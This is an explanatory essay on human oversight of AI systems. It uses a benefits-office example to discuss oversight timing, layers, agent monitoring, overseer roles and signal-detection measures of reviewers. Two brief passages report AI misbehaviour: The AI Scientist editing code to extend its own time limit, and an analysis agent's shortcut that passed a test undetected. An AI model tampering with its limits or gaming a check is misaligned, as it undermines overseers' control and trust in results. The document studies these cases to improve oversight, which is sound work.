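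Manheim and Homewood suggest that organisations with no better measure multiply their rates of coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose the weekly reviewer opens every refusal and recognises 80% of the wrongful ones, and the office pays 90% of the claimants she identifies. The result is 72%, or 72 of the week's 100 wrongly refused claimants. A daily check with the same detection rate, which corrects every error it finds, reaches 80%. The measure doesn't account for time, however. With the daily check, 80 people never receive a wrongful refusal, while the 72 people helped by the weekly review receive one and wait for their money.

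The test also depends on what "takes effect" means, which Baum and Laux don't define. Suppose the office wrongly refuses to renew a claim on the 10th of the month, and the claimant's last payment covers her until the 31st. A reviewer who corrects the refusal on the 15th is too late to stop the refusal letter but can still prevent a missed payment. The review is asynchronous if the refusal takes effect when she gets the letter, but synchronous if it takes effect when she misses a payment. An office should therefore decide which harm it wants to prevent and set the time limit for review accordingly.

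Another case fits none of the three modes well. The auditor who gets a wrongly refused claimant paid corrects one past decision, after the refusal has taken effect and without changing the system's future behaviour. Baum and Laux describe asynchronous involvement as shaping future decisions, which leaves out this kind of correction. Manheim and Homewood count both appeals to a human and the correction of wrong decisions as remedial oversight, and note that it is limited mainly by whether anyone can reverse the action or at least make up for it. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent transfer, but a late payment to a claimant does not undo an eviction that has already happened.

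Every design choice limits what a system will do, but Baum and Laux name three features that together distinguish the anticipatory mode from ordinary design. The person acts on a process that is already under way on the provider's timescale, she has a particular setting in mind, and she can revise the limits after seeing how the system behaves. If the office discovers that the system misreads medical certificates and decides that it may no longer refuse claims that include one, that decision has all three features. The provider's choice of a model architecture is just design, because nobody will revisit it while the system is in service.

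An overseer in Baum and Laux's sense must be prepared and able to monitor the system, so setting a limit is not enough to make someone an overseer.

### Harms that no single file shows

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight differently, into at least three layers: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns over many outputs, and compliance oversight of adherence to laws and contracts. The benefits office's contract, for example, might cap the error rate at 0.5%. A compliance officer who learned that the rate was 1% could demand that the provider retrain the system.

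The layers partly match the modes, because correcting a letter before it goes out is synchronous and retraining the system after reviewing a month's statistics is asynchronous. But the layers differ mainly in what people look for and what they can change. Gaube and colleagues describe compliance oversight as real-time monitoring, but in their example, a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining, presumably after some patients have had a problem.

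Some harms can be detected only at the systemic layer. Suppose that 400 of the day's claims come from the harbour district and 400 from the hill district, and that the system wrongly refuses eight from the harbour and four from the hill. Even someone who knew about all 12 errors could attribute the difference to chance, so the clerks could not establish unequal treatment that day, however attentive they were. After 20 working days at the same rate, the totals are 160 and 80, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

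Correcting individual letters would not remove the inequality either. If the clerks caught 80% of the wrongful refusals in both districts, 32 people in the harbour district and 16 in the hill district would still be wrongly refused that month. Fewer people would be affected, but claimants from the harbour district would remain twice as likely to be wrongly refused. To change this, someone has to find out why the system treats the districts differently.

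Drift, a gradual decline in a system's performance, is similar. If wrongful refusals rise from 20 a day to 30 over half a year, no single file looks different from before. Gaube and colleagues note that such signals may emerge only in aggregate or be spread over several parts of a system, which makes it hard to decide what each overseer should see. Conversely, the engineer cannot see from monthly statistics that one claimant's certificate was misread. Overseers at different layers therefore need to share information. A clerk who sees a third misread certificate in a week should be able to report it to someone who can check how common the problem is.

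Reviewing a system in hindsight can also miss errors. Manheim and Homewood point out that feedback can mask them, as it has in predictive policing, where police find more crime where a system sends them, which makes the system appear to have been right. The benefits office would make a similar mistake if it measured accuracy by complaints. If claimants in the harbour district rarely complained, perhaps because many of them struggle with official letters, the system would look most accurate there even if it was harming that district more than any other.

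Finding a failure later can be worthwhile even when nobody can undo it. Manheim and Homewood argue that doing so can warn other firms and give managers an incentive to reduce risks beforehand. They add that firms have an incentive to hide failures or not look hard for them, so this kind of oversight may need outside auditors. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* predicts that delayed review will become more common because it scales better as AI systems act more independently.

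### AI agents that act in many fast steps

The benefits system makes one decision per claim. An AI agent that handled the same claims might request documents, search a register, calculate the entitlement and write the letter. If it took 40 steps per claim, it would take 80,000 steps a day, and a clerk who checked every step over eight hours would have about a third of a second for each.

The timing of a person's involvement therefore matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves an agent's overall plan cannot catch an error in the details of one step, while someone who sees every step may miss the important one among hundreds.

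In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) studied such problems in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on scientific tasks. They argue that people who use agents delegate both the work and the judgement about how to do it, and that failures can arise when the agent turns a goal into a plan or the plan into actions. The report examines three ways to oversee an agent's work: auditing it afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering it beforehand.

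Post-hoc auditing is necessary because a correct result can hide a wrong procedure. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged these across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result passed the test, and the researchers noticed the shortcut only when they retraced the agent's steps.

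However, retracing the steps can be a lot of work. In a study that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to find out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. Asking an agent to explain itself is not a reliable shortcut, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

People who monitor an agent in real time also face too much information, and they have less time to deal with it. Passi and Singh recommend showing them a few cues that reveal a serious failure while they can still act. Their example is a graph of a walking fly's left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall alternately, and if they don't, the agent has probably analysed the wrong data. But smaller errors may not show up in the graph. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one,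 and an agent that doesn't account for this may attach every label to the wrong video frame while the graph still looks plausible.

The evidence on monitoring is the weakest of the three. The laboratory's researchers run prepared tests and study the records afterwards, rather than watching agents continuously. The graph therefore shows what a useful cue might look like, but not that anyone using the cue would have stopped an agent in time.

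Steering means restricting and instructing an agent before it starts. A user can limit which files it may open, cap its computing time, require approval for certain actions and explain how to do the task. The researchers disagreed about how much to explain. Short instructions left the method to the agent and its mistaken assumptions, while detailed ones risked revealing the solution, so that a success would show little about the agent's ability. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions but cost more to run with detailed ones. Outside a test, revealing the solution is not a problem in itself, but a user who has to explain every step gains little from delegating the work.

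Software developers seem to combine these approaches. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies four kinds of work among developers who use agents. They give instructions and set limits beforehand, plan with the agent, monitor it as it works and review the results.

### Setting limits in advance

The argument for setting limits in advance is mainly about speed. Baum and Laux suggest that agents may act too fast, too opaquely and on too large a scale for people to correct them during or after their actions, but that people can still restrict in advance what an agent may do. Baum and colleagues develop this into a philosophical argument that there are structural limits to reacting to an agent's actions, whether individually or in patterns. Gaube and colleagues also expect that real-time oversight may be infeasible for some systems of interacting agents, and that these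 systems may need guardrails before deployment.

Engineers have long overseen simpler machines this way. Fuel injection, an example from Manheim and Homewood, runs too quickly for any human to supervise, so engineers set its limits beforehand and the machinery enforces them. This works because they know the system and the conditions it will meet. Manheim and Homewood argue that it becomes impossible to design controls that limit a system's failures if the context changes or nobody has restricted what the system may do.

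An agent that handles benefit claims is much less predictable than a fuel pump. A related objection to automatic kill switches, raised in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), is that somebody has to anticipate and specify the events that trigger a shutdown. Similarly, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found that developers' precautions depend on the failures they imagine or have already encountered.

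An agent may also tamper with its limits. In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested The AI Scientist, a system meant to carry out research by itself. When its experiments exceeded the time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A limit doesn't reliably constrain an agent that can rewrite it, so the people who set the limit need to enforce it somewhere the agent has no access.

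The objection about foresight is weaker against limits that list permitted actions than against those that list forbidden events. The office can deny an agent permission to send refusals without imagining every way it could misread a certificate. It only has to decide that a wrongful refusal is serious enough to need a person. Its staff must then deal with 300 refusals a day, and *Regulating AI Agents* warns that oversight can cost so much that it undermines the reason for using agents.

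Permitted decisions can also be wrong. If the office lets the agent refuse claims, all 20 of the day's wrongful refusals are within the agent's limits. Advance limits are therefore better at ruling out the worst outcomes than at preventing ordinary errors, and the office can improve them only by examining what the agent has done. If the office first learns about the misread certificates from a monthly review, its new rule comes too late for everyone refused because of them that month, unless someone was also checking refusals before they went out.

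## Who counts as an overseer, and who is only a user?

A benefits office needs someone to check refusals before they go out. A caseworker who already uses the AI system all day is well placed to do this because she knows the claims and has the files open. However, her job is to get claims decided, and an overseer must be willing to delay them. Claimants might also do some of the checking, since each knows her own case better than anyone in the office.

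### The task layer and the oversight layer

Gaube and colleagues separate using an AI system from overseeing it by describing two layers. The task layer contains the job that the AI system does or helps with, the system itself, the people who work with it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer contains the job of reducing the risks that arise in the task layer, and has its own staff, procedures and often software. Overseers watch the users as well as the system, so a supervisor who finds nothing wrong with the system's recommendations may still have to step in if caseworkers misread them. The oversight layer always needs people, even if the system decides everything by itself and the task layer has none.

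The main example is a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain. It marks suspect regions on a CT scan and estimates the probability of a haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency doctor reviews the marks, interprets the images and decides quickly what to do. The tool and the doctor may miss a bleed, diagnose it late or put the patient through an unnecessary procedure. In this example the doctor is a user. The overseers are a senior radiologist, who audits decisions and looks for faulty outputs, and a clinical safety officer, who checks whether the tool's performance is drifting. They may have software that records diagnoses and flags possible mistakes. The hospital also has to give them time to review cases and a way to talk to the doctors who use the tool.

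The doctor is only a user, even though she can disregard the tool's marks, because she checks them in order to diagnose one patient, as she would if a junior colleague had made them. The senior radiologist is an overseer because she is trying to find out whether the tool, and the doctors who rely on it, are making mistakes. If she covers a night shift and reads new scans herself, she is a user that night, despite her rank.

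Gaube and colleagues stress that the people in their framework represent roles, and that one person can have several. Their radiologist who overrides a diagnostic system's output is both a user and a real-time overseer. This is consistent with the brain-scan example only if her hospital has made her an overseer, because under the framework an organisation must assign oversight explicitly. The same override can therefore count as oversight in one hospital and ordinary use in another.

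The two overrides are equally good for the current patient but can differ in their effect on later ones. A radiologist whom the hospital has made responsible for oversight has a duty to report the tool's error and someone to report it to. A radiologist elsewhere without that responsibility may correct the diagnosis and move on, and the tool will then make the same mistake again.

### A patient and a chatbot

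The difference between an overseer and a user is clearest when the user cannot oversee the system. Suppose a patient tells a mental-health chatbot that he has hardly slept for a week and wants to stop taking his medication, and the chatbot congratulates him on taking charge of his life. A nurse following the conversation from a control room can interrupt it, call the patient or bring in a doctor. The nurse is an overseer, but Langer and colleagues note that the patient is not.

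The patient can doubt an answer, close the app or report the conversation, all of which resemble oversight. But he came for help, and nobody has taught him to recognise unsafe advice. His condition may also make him a poor judge of it, since an answer that encourages him to stop his medication may be what he hoped to hear. The nurse also has to watch the patient's own messages for signs that he is at risk, even if every reply from the chatbot is sensible.

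Another reason not to call him an overseer is that the provider could then blame him, arguing that he had a chance to catch the bad advice and missed it.

It is harder to find someone to fill the nurse's role at home. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg pointed out at the Dagstuhl seminar that the EU AI Act does not require private end-users to oversee the systems they use. She also asked what applies when there is no deployer, as with a smart toy, since the deployer has to assign overseers. A parent could oversee the toy, since she can take it away and has good reason to if it is harmful. But no organisation has appointed or trained her, and she will miss most of the conversations, so she fits Gaube and colleagues' definition poorly. The provider is the only organisation left that could appoint someone, but its staff would then be listening to children's conversations with their toys.

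### One person in both roles

Baum and Laux call it "role duality" when someone both takes part in a decision process and oversees it. A caseworker in the benefits office has both roles if she must approve every letter before it goes out and is also responsible for noticing when the system fails. They see some advantage in this, because taking part keeps her engaged and familiar with the cases, whereas a supervisor watching a screen where little happens may be neither.

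The disadvantage is that she is judging a process she is part of. Baum and Laux warn of role conflicts, conflicts of interest and automation bias. Suppose she has signed several hundred refusals before she begins to suspect that the system misreads medical certificates. To report the fault, she would have to admit that she signed wrongful refusals, which a separate overseer would not have to do.

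Her judgement may also have adapted to the system. Baum and Laux suggest asking whether a person could, in principle, have reached the same judgement without the system. A radiologist who looks at a mammogram with AI-generated marks could have examined it without them. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries that an AI system projects into her field of view could not have seen those boundaries without the projection. Most cases fall in between. The caseworker can still read a certificate herself, but after years of reading the system's summaries she may look only for what they usually mention.

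An office can avoid role duality by employing two people, but this isn't always feasible. A small hospital may have only one radiologist on duty at night. Baum and Laux propose two remedies for such cases.

One option is to leave the person in both roles and add an independent overseer at another layer, who looks at patterns across many decisions or at compliance with the rules. Suppose the caseworker has stopped reading and signs all 300 of the day's refusals, 20 of which are wrong. If a colleague rereads a random 30 of them at five minutes each, she spends two and a half hours and can expect to find two wrongful refusals. After a week she will have found about ten, and the office will know that it has a problem. The other 18 wrongful refusals still go out each day until the office acts. The colleague also has to be independent in practice. If the same manager judges both women by the number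 of letters they send, the colleague has much the same reason to keep quiet as the caseworker.

The other remedy is to design the system to show where the person's judgement disagrees with an independent benchmark. The office could ask the caseworker to decide some claims before she sees the system's decision, and then show her where the two differ. It could also compare each refusal with the official income register. A mismatch would give her a reason to open a file she would otherwise have signed. This works only if the benchmark does not share the system's faults. A second AI model trained on the same past decisions might misread the same certificates, and its agreement would make the caseworker more confident in a wrongful refusal.

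Baum and Laux offer no evidence on how well either remedy works, and they accept that neither removes the tension. The remedies do address different weaknesses. A mismatch on the screen can help a caseworker who has stopped paying attention, but it will not make her report a fault that embarrasses her, so the office needs the colleague for that.

### Whom to appoint

If the office appoints a separate overseer, it can choose among people who see very different things. Gaube and colleagues mention experts in the subject, people trained specifically to monitor AI systems or take over from them, developers and compliance officers. Lauber-Rönsberg notes that overseers may also be external third parties. In the benefits office, their strengths and blind spots might look like this:

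| Overseer | Is well placed to see | May miss |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced caseworker | That a certificate extends a claim the system refused | That errors have become more frequent since the last update |
| Person trained to spot AI failures | That the system cites a document that isn't in the file | That a plausible refusal misapplies benefits law |
| The provider's developer | That performance has drifted, and which change caused it | That local doctors use a certificate missing from the test data |
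| Compliance officer | That the error rate exceeds the limit in the contract | Harm that neither the contract nor the law measures |
| Outside contractor | That the system does worse here than in other offices | Whatever the office doesn't pass on |
| Team | Most of the above, if its members share what they know | Problems that each member leaves to the others |

The experienced caseworker and the person trained to spot AI failures would each catch errors the other would miss. A caseworker could probably learn where the system tends to fail more easily than a technician could learn benefits law, so an office that can afford only one of them might train a caseworker. She would still be comparing outputs with what she knows of the subject, whereas developers, as Gaube and colleagues point out, can compare the system's performance with benchmarks.

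A developer is often the only person who can repair the fault, but she works for the company that sells the system. If claimants' files never leave the office, she also depends on the office to tell her what went wrong. A compliance officer can demand a repair under the contract without the files or technical knowledge. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the officer could also monitor whether frontline staff and developers are talking to each other. In the benefits office, she might find that a caseworker reported the misread certificates three weeks ago and nobody replied.

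An outside contractor doesn't have to meet the manager's targets, but she has incentives of her own. If the office pays her per file, she earns more by reading faster, and if she finds too much she may lose the next contract. She also needs the authority to hold a letter back. Without it, she can only write to someone who has it. The lawyers at the Dagstuhl seminar asked what organisations should have to ensure when they outsource oversight, but did not answer the question in their report.

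A team can combine these views, and Gaube and colleagues think oversight often has to be shared among several people, each with explicit tasks and responsibilities. When they applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. A second reader may therefore add less than the office expects. If two caseworkers read every refusal and each independently recognises 80% of the wrongful ones, together they catch 96%, or about 19 of the day's 20. If each reads less carefully because the other is there, and recognises only 55%, together they catch about 80%, the same as one careful reader. And if both read the same misleading summary, they will tend to miss the same errors.

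### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

The tutor study mentioned earlier, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed subject experts who became overseers. The users were 159 students in a university statistics course who worked through exercises with an AI learning assistant. Eight tutors, all advanced students in computer science or related subjects, served as overseers. Besides holding weekly tutorials and grading exercises, they had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and give feedback on how the assistant had behaved. They knew enough statistics to teach it but were less sure of their understanding of AI, rating their knowledge of language models at 3.25 out of 5 on average.

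A researcher sat in on the tutors' weekly meetings for three months. The research team held workshops with the tutors after six and twelve weeks and gave them four questionnaires. In week nine, the team introduced a new interface it had designed in response to the tutors' complaints.

The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant during the course. Eight tutors doing five reviews a week each would complete 480 in twelve weeks, so they could leave most of the interactions unread. They found the workload manageable but repetitive. One called it "boring" and said it "didn't feel like it was the job of a tutor". Above all, they could not tell whether their feedback had any effect.

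The tutors' feedback had no effect on the assistant for the first eight weeks, because the lecturer wanted to establish how good it was before exposing students to changes based on it. The team used it to revise the assistant's instructions only once, in week nine. From then on, the assistant was supposed to explain less and give away less in its hints. The new interface also let tutors send messages to students, who could not reply. Until then, the university had assigned the tutors to monitor the assistant but given them no way to correct an answer or warn the student who had received it. They were hardly overseers during that time by Gaube and colleagues' definition, which includes intervening.

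The tutors also disagreed about what a good answer was, and sometimes contradicted themselves. One reported seeing a problem in one chat and "the opposite" in another. They asked for a shared standard, and the researchers concluded that no interface could supply it. The teaching team, or whoever deploys or provides the assistant, has to decide how the assistant should behave. Otherwise, whichever tutor opens the conversation decides. The benefits office would have the same problem if nobody had settled whether a certificate that arrives a day late still counts, because a claimant's money would depend on which caseworker read her file.

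Tutors particularly liked two additions to the interface, a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for discussing them with each other. The doubts about impact remained. Some tutors found it meaningful to learn from the assistant's answers, but the researchers warn that overseers who learn from a system may come to depend on it for the judgement they need to assess it.

The study covered only eight tutors on one course, over about three weeks with the new interface, so it cannot establish how common these problems are. It examined how the work felt to the tutors and did not measure how many bad answers they caught. But it shows that an organisation can choose qualified people and assign them to oversight without giving them what they need to reduce a risk.

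### Users who find what experts miss

The students saw every answer the assistant gave them, including those that no tutor read. Motahhare Eslami, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that such users can be overseers too. She described in her talk at the Dagstuhl seminar a shift from formal audits by experts towards "everyday oversight", in which users investigate, document and publicise algorithms' failures. She considers expert audits essential, but says they often miss harms to the public, particularly to marginalised communities.

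The idea goes back to *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021), which analysed real cases in which people noticed harmful behaviour in a system they were using and drew attention to it. It argued that even users who don't understand the algorithm can find problems that centrally organised audits miss. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) adds that users in these cases came together on their own to form and test hypotheses about bias.

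Users can notice problems that auditors don't think to test for. When researchers showed people with disabilities AI-generated pictures of disabled people, the participants pointed out that the pictures mostly showed wheelchair users who seemed sad and lonely. In the benefits office, a claimant knows what her certificate says. If the system misreads it and the refusal letter gives the reason, she may recognise within seconds an error that would take a caseworker five minutes to find.

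Eslami and her colleagues built a platform to make this kind of auditing more systematic. In *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 45 students at a US university used it to look for harmful biases in the image generator Stable Diffusion. After a ten-minute introduction, the students worked alone for 40 minutes, and they could continue discussing their findings online for three weeks. The platform can show the results of two prompts side by side, and 74% of the 164 reports the students submitted relied on comparing prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to much better-quality pictures of "Indian people".

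Ten industry practitioners who evaluate generative AI looked at the platform and the reports. In interviews, they said they found the reports useful and could imagine using the platform in their own work, but they did not try to use the reports to repair a product.

The study also exposed some weaknesses of user auditing. Of the 205 labels that students used to say which group was affected, 141 referred to race or gender, even though the platform pointed out neglected topics. Dozens of reports were hard to interpret. Deng and colleagues recruited 84 online workers to check the reports, and on average about 80% of those who checked a report could understand why its author saw harm. In a few cases the researchers understood the harm but most of the workers did not. The researchers suspect that the students who wrote these reports belonged to groups with few members among the workers. A company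 that discarded every report most checkers failed to understand could lose the kind of findings it wanted from users.

AI can help users search more widely for failures in a system, but it may also do some of their judging for them. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 people to provoke failures in an AI shopping assistant, with and without the help of AI agents. The agents suggested what to try, assessed whether an answer was a failure and drafted the reports. With the agents, the average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and people tried a wider range of approaches. But they often accepted the agents' assessments and drafts with little change, even though people were involved specifically to judge whether an answer was harmful. Park and colleagues also interviewed practitioners, who regarded the agents as additional systems that someone has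 to evaluate.

### Can a complaint count as oversight?

Under Gaube and colleagues' definition, an overseer must be assigned to the work and able to intervene. Someone who comes across a failure in everyday use meets neither requirement. She can stop using the system or complain publicly, but she can't correct what it does to the next person. Participants in the *WeAudit* study came closer because researchers had recruited them and introduced them to the task, but they had no power over Stable Diffusion. In both studies, the researchers left it to practitioners to act on the findings. Practitioners whose employer has assigned them to do so are the overseers, and the users supply them with evidence.

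A supporter of everyday oversight could object to the requirement that overseers be assigned. The organisation whose system is causing harm also appoints the overseers, and it may appoint nobody who would notice the harm or want to. Users can find problems without being appointed. This is a good reason to take their findings seriously, and to have someone outside the organisation do so. It is a weaker reason to call users overseers, because the director of the benefits office could then count 400 wrongly refused claimants a month as part of his oversight arrangements.

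He also could not rely on claimants' complaints to learn where the system fails, because those in the district it harms most may be the least likely to complain.

The two sides also have partly different concerns. Eslami wants a wider range of people to be able to hold AI systems accountable, and a claimant can do so by publicising a wrongful refusal months later. Gaube and colleagues want to know who is supposed to reduce the risk while the system is in use, and the claimant usually has no means of doing so.

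An office could give her the means by appointing a panel of claimants and training them. It could show them a sample of anonymised refusals each week and let them suspend all refusals that involve a medical certificate until someone has investigated. They would then be overseers as well as users, with a conflict of interest of their own, because they would like claims to be paid. As long as the system's only errors are wrongful refusals, that conflict would do little harm and might make them more alert than the caseworkers. But the office would need somebody else to look for wrongful approvals.

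## What must an overseer know, be able to do and want?

Someone appointed to look for wrongful decisions may not find them, or may find them and do nothing. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective at reducing risk only if she has all four of the following: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

### The four conditions

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Suppose a clerk in the benefits office recognises a wrongful refusal and clicks "hold" to stop it, but the button has not worked since the last update, and the letter goes out. Sterz and colleagues call an option like this button a pseudo-option. An option can be real even if it is unattractive, so a worker who could halt a whole production line for fun has causal power, even though using it that way would be foolish. How much power an overseer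 needs depends on the setting. Someone who works beside a factory robot may need a stop button. If an AI tool recommends university applicants, the overseer may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it. The overseer doesn't need perfect knowledge, only enough to achieve her objectives. She has to recognise the risk and know which interventions she has and what they will do. For example, a supervisor might see that the system has started refusing every claim. Her halt button works, and she is calm and conscientious, but she leaves the system running because she wrongly believes that halting it would delete the day's claims.

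An overseer has self-control if she can decide on any course of action open to her and then carry it out. Sterz and colleagues mention people who lack it because they are severely short of sleep, under the influence of drugs or having a seizure. Such people will often miss the problem, so they lack knowledge as well. A supervisor who sees the mass refusals, knows that the button is safe and wants to press it, but freezes in panic, lacks only self-control. The job itself can also undermine self-control, for example if watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that no normal person could keep her mind on it. Acting on reflex is compatible with self-control. Sterz and colleagues think that someone who slams the stop button milliseconds before a robot injures a worker has still made a decision.

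An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce risks while giving suitable weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues describe a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. He has the power, knowledge and self-control to do his job, but he uses them to do harm. More ordinary motives can also be unfitting. A clerk may recognise a wrongful refusal and sign it anyway because her manager tracks how many letters she sends.

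Competence helps an overseer meet the four conditions, so it is not a fifth. A competent clerk is more likely to know what is wrong and to use her power well. Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that can help or hinder an overseer, from the design of the system to her tiredness and available time. Training is the only one they link to all four conditions. Making overseers account for their decisions may make them more careful, but a clerk who has to file a report on every letter she holds back may let doubtful ones through.

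### Responsibility plus good intentions

Sterz and colleagues summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They call a person morally responsible for something if she has the power to affect it (causal power), knows enough about her situation (epistemic access), and can choose an action and carry it out (self-control). The racist overseer is therefore responsible for the harm he does, but he isn't effective. The supervisor with the false belief about her halt button is neither effective nor responsible.

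The formula is true by definition, but the definitions may not match what people normally mean by "responsible" and "effective".

Suppose a clerk drinks all night and misses every wrongful refusal the next day. At her desk she lacks self-control, so by the definition she is not responsible for missing them, although most people would blame her. Sterz and colleagues could reply that she was responsible the evening before, when she was sober and knew she had to work. This reply is less convincing for a clerk whose attention has slipped so gradually that she never noticed. After months in which nothing seems to go wrong, people may stop checking, which psychologists call learned carelessness. Sterz and colleagues say this could be a problem of self-control or of intentions. By the definition, the clerk is responsible for what she misses if her intentions have changed, but not if she has lost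 self-control.

The meaning of "effective" is also open to dispute. The European Data Protection Supervisor calls oversight effective if human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and Gaube and colleagues likewise judge it by whether harms become fewer and less severe. Sterz and colleagues instead define effectiveness by conditions the overseer must meet. The definitions seem to conflict if an alert, well-meaning clerk with real authority makes the results worse. Sterz and colleagues could say that she didn't know enough, because they require enough knowledge to achieve her objectives. But then her office could find out whether she knew enough only by looking at the results. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much knowledge and power is enough, and describe their definition as intentionally vague because different settings require different levels of each.

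The formula is more helpful for deciding whom to hold responsible. A clerk with 14 seconds per letter cannot know enough about each claim, so she is not morally responsible for the wrongful refusals she signs. The director may be, if he knew about her workload and could have changed it. Sterz and colleagues allow that several people can share responsibility and warn against treating their definition as a legal one.

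### Hits and false alarms

Detecting errors is one part of an overseer's job, and her performance at it can be measured. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, which distinguishes her sensitivity (how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones) from her response bias (how readily she reports an error, given the evidence she sees). Both affect how many errors she reports.

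Suppose each file leaves the clerk with some degree of suspicion. Wrong decisions look more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. Her criterion is the degree of suspicion at which she intervenes. Her hit rate is the share of wrong decisions in which she does so, and her false-alarm rate is the share of correct decisions in which she does so. In simple versions of the theory, suspicion follows a bell curve for the correct decisions and another of the same width for the wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the formula:

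d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0. Someone who flags correct and wrong decisions equally often has a sensitivity of zero.

The benefits system makes 2,000 decisions a day, of which 20 are wrong. Suppose the clerk who reviews them has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. She catches 16 errors but also overrides 198 of the 1,980 correct decisions, so about 7% of her 214 interventions are justified. Her sensitivity is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1, which means she is far better than chance at recognising errors. Yet her review leaves 202 wrong decisions instead of 20, because errors are so rare.

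If all mistakes are equally bad, this clerk makes the results worse whenever fewer than one in nine of the system's decisions are wrong. At the office's error rate of one in a hundred, she does more good than harm only if correcting an error is worth more than about 12 times as much as leaving a correct decision alone. If she passed the 214 files she would have overridden to a careful colleague instead, he would need almost 18 hours to check them at five minutes each.

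The clerk could demand more evidence before she intervenes. The table shows what happens if her sensitivity stays at 2.1 and only her criterion changes. The numbers of decisions are rounded.

| Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught | Correct decisions overridden | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 10% | 16 | 198 | 202 |
| Strict | 53% | 2% | 11 | 40 | 49 |
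| Very strict | 17% | 0.1% | 3 | 2 | 19 |

Even with the very strict criterion, she barely improves on the system alone. To benefit more from her review, the office has to either raise her sensitivity, perhaps by giving her more time or showing her the original documents, or change which files she reviews.

Changing which files the clerk reviews makes a large difference. The system approves 1,700 claims a day and refuses 300, and all 20 errors are among the refusals. With the lenient criterion, 170 of the clerk's 198 false alarms overturn correct approvals, so 170 people lose money they are entitled to, while 16 who were wrongly refused get theirs. If she reviews only the refusals, and her rates of catching errors and raising false alarms stay the same, she still catches 16 errors but has only 28 false alarms. About 36% of her interventions are then justified, and her false alarms cost the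 office money rather than the claimants.

These figures also show why it isn't enough for an inspector to test the clerk by adding 50 files with known errors to the pile. A clerk who flagged every file would catch all 50. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science warns that simple accuracy measures often confuse sensitivity with bias. To tell them apart, the inspector must also include files she knows to be correct and count how many the clerk flags.

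The same distinction helps to explain why someone catches fewer errors as a shift goes on. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) points out that either sensitivity or the criterion may have changed, and that the usual experiments produce too few false alarms to tell which. If the clerk's hit rate falls from 80% to 53% and her false-alarm rate from 10% to 2%, she is as good at recognising errors as before but more reluctant to act. If her hit rate falls to 53% but her false-alarm rate stays at 10%, her sensitivity has dropped to about 1.4. A break might help her in that case, but it would do little for a clerk who is reluctant because every intervention means filing a report.

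Because of automation bias, a clerk who trusts the system may want more evidence before she contradicts it, or may not look for evidence at all. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is a preference for human predictions even where an algorithm has proved more accurate. Laux cites experiments that found it in both laypeople and experts. Other experiments found that laypeople follow advice more closely if they believe it comes from an algorithm, though less so when they have to choose between that advice and their own judgement. Laux infers that untrained overseers may be more prone to automation bias, while experts may do worse because they rely too much on their own judgement.

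A clerk should also choose her criterion according to how much harm each kind of mistake does, but she may not do this unless someone tells her to. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which non-experts performed a simulated medical task. The researchers found no evidence that the type of error an AI system made affected people's willingness to follow it. Physicians typically weigh missed cases and false positives differently, and the researchers suggest that the participants may not have done so, though they did not measure this. An office that considers a wrongful refusal worse than an overpayment would be wise to say so in the clerk's instructions.

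Unfair decisions are harder to count than inaccurate ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue that signal detection theory applies to them too, but only once someone has chosen a standard of fairness. Suppose the system refuses 20% of claims from one district and 10% from another, because people in the first district send in incomplete forms more often. An overseer who expects equal refusal rates will report this as unfair, while one who expects equal treatment of equally complete claims will not. Until the office chooses between these standards, nobody can say whether the first overseer has raised a false alarm or the second has missed a real problem.

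### Taking over, catching errors and doing better together

What counts as good performance also depends on what the office wants from its overseers. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding aims: taking over when the system fails (handover), catching its errors (error detection), and working with it to do better than either would alone (synergy).

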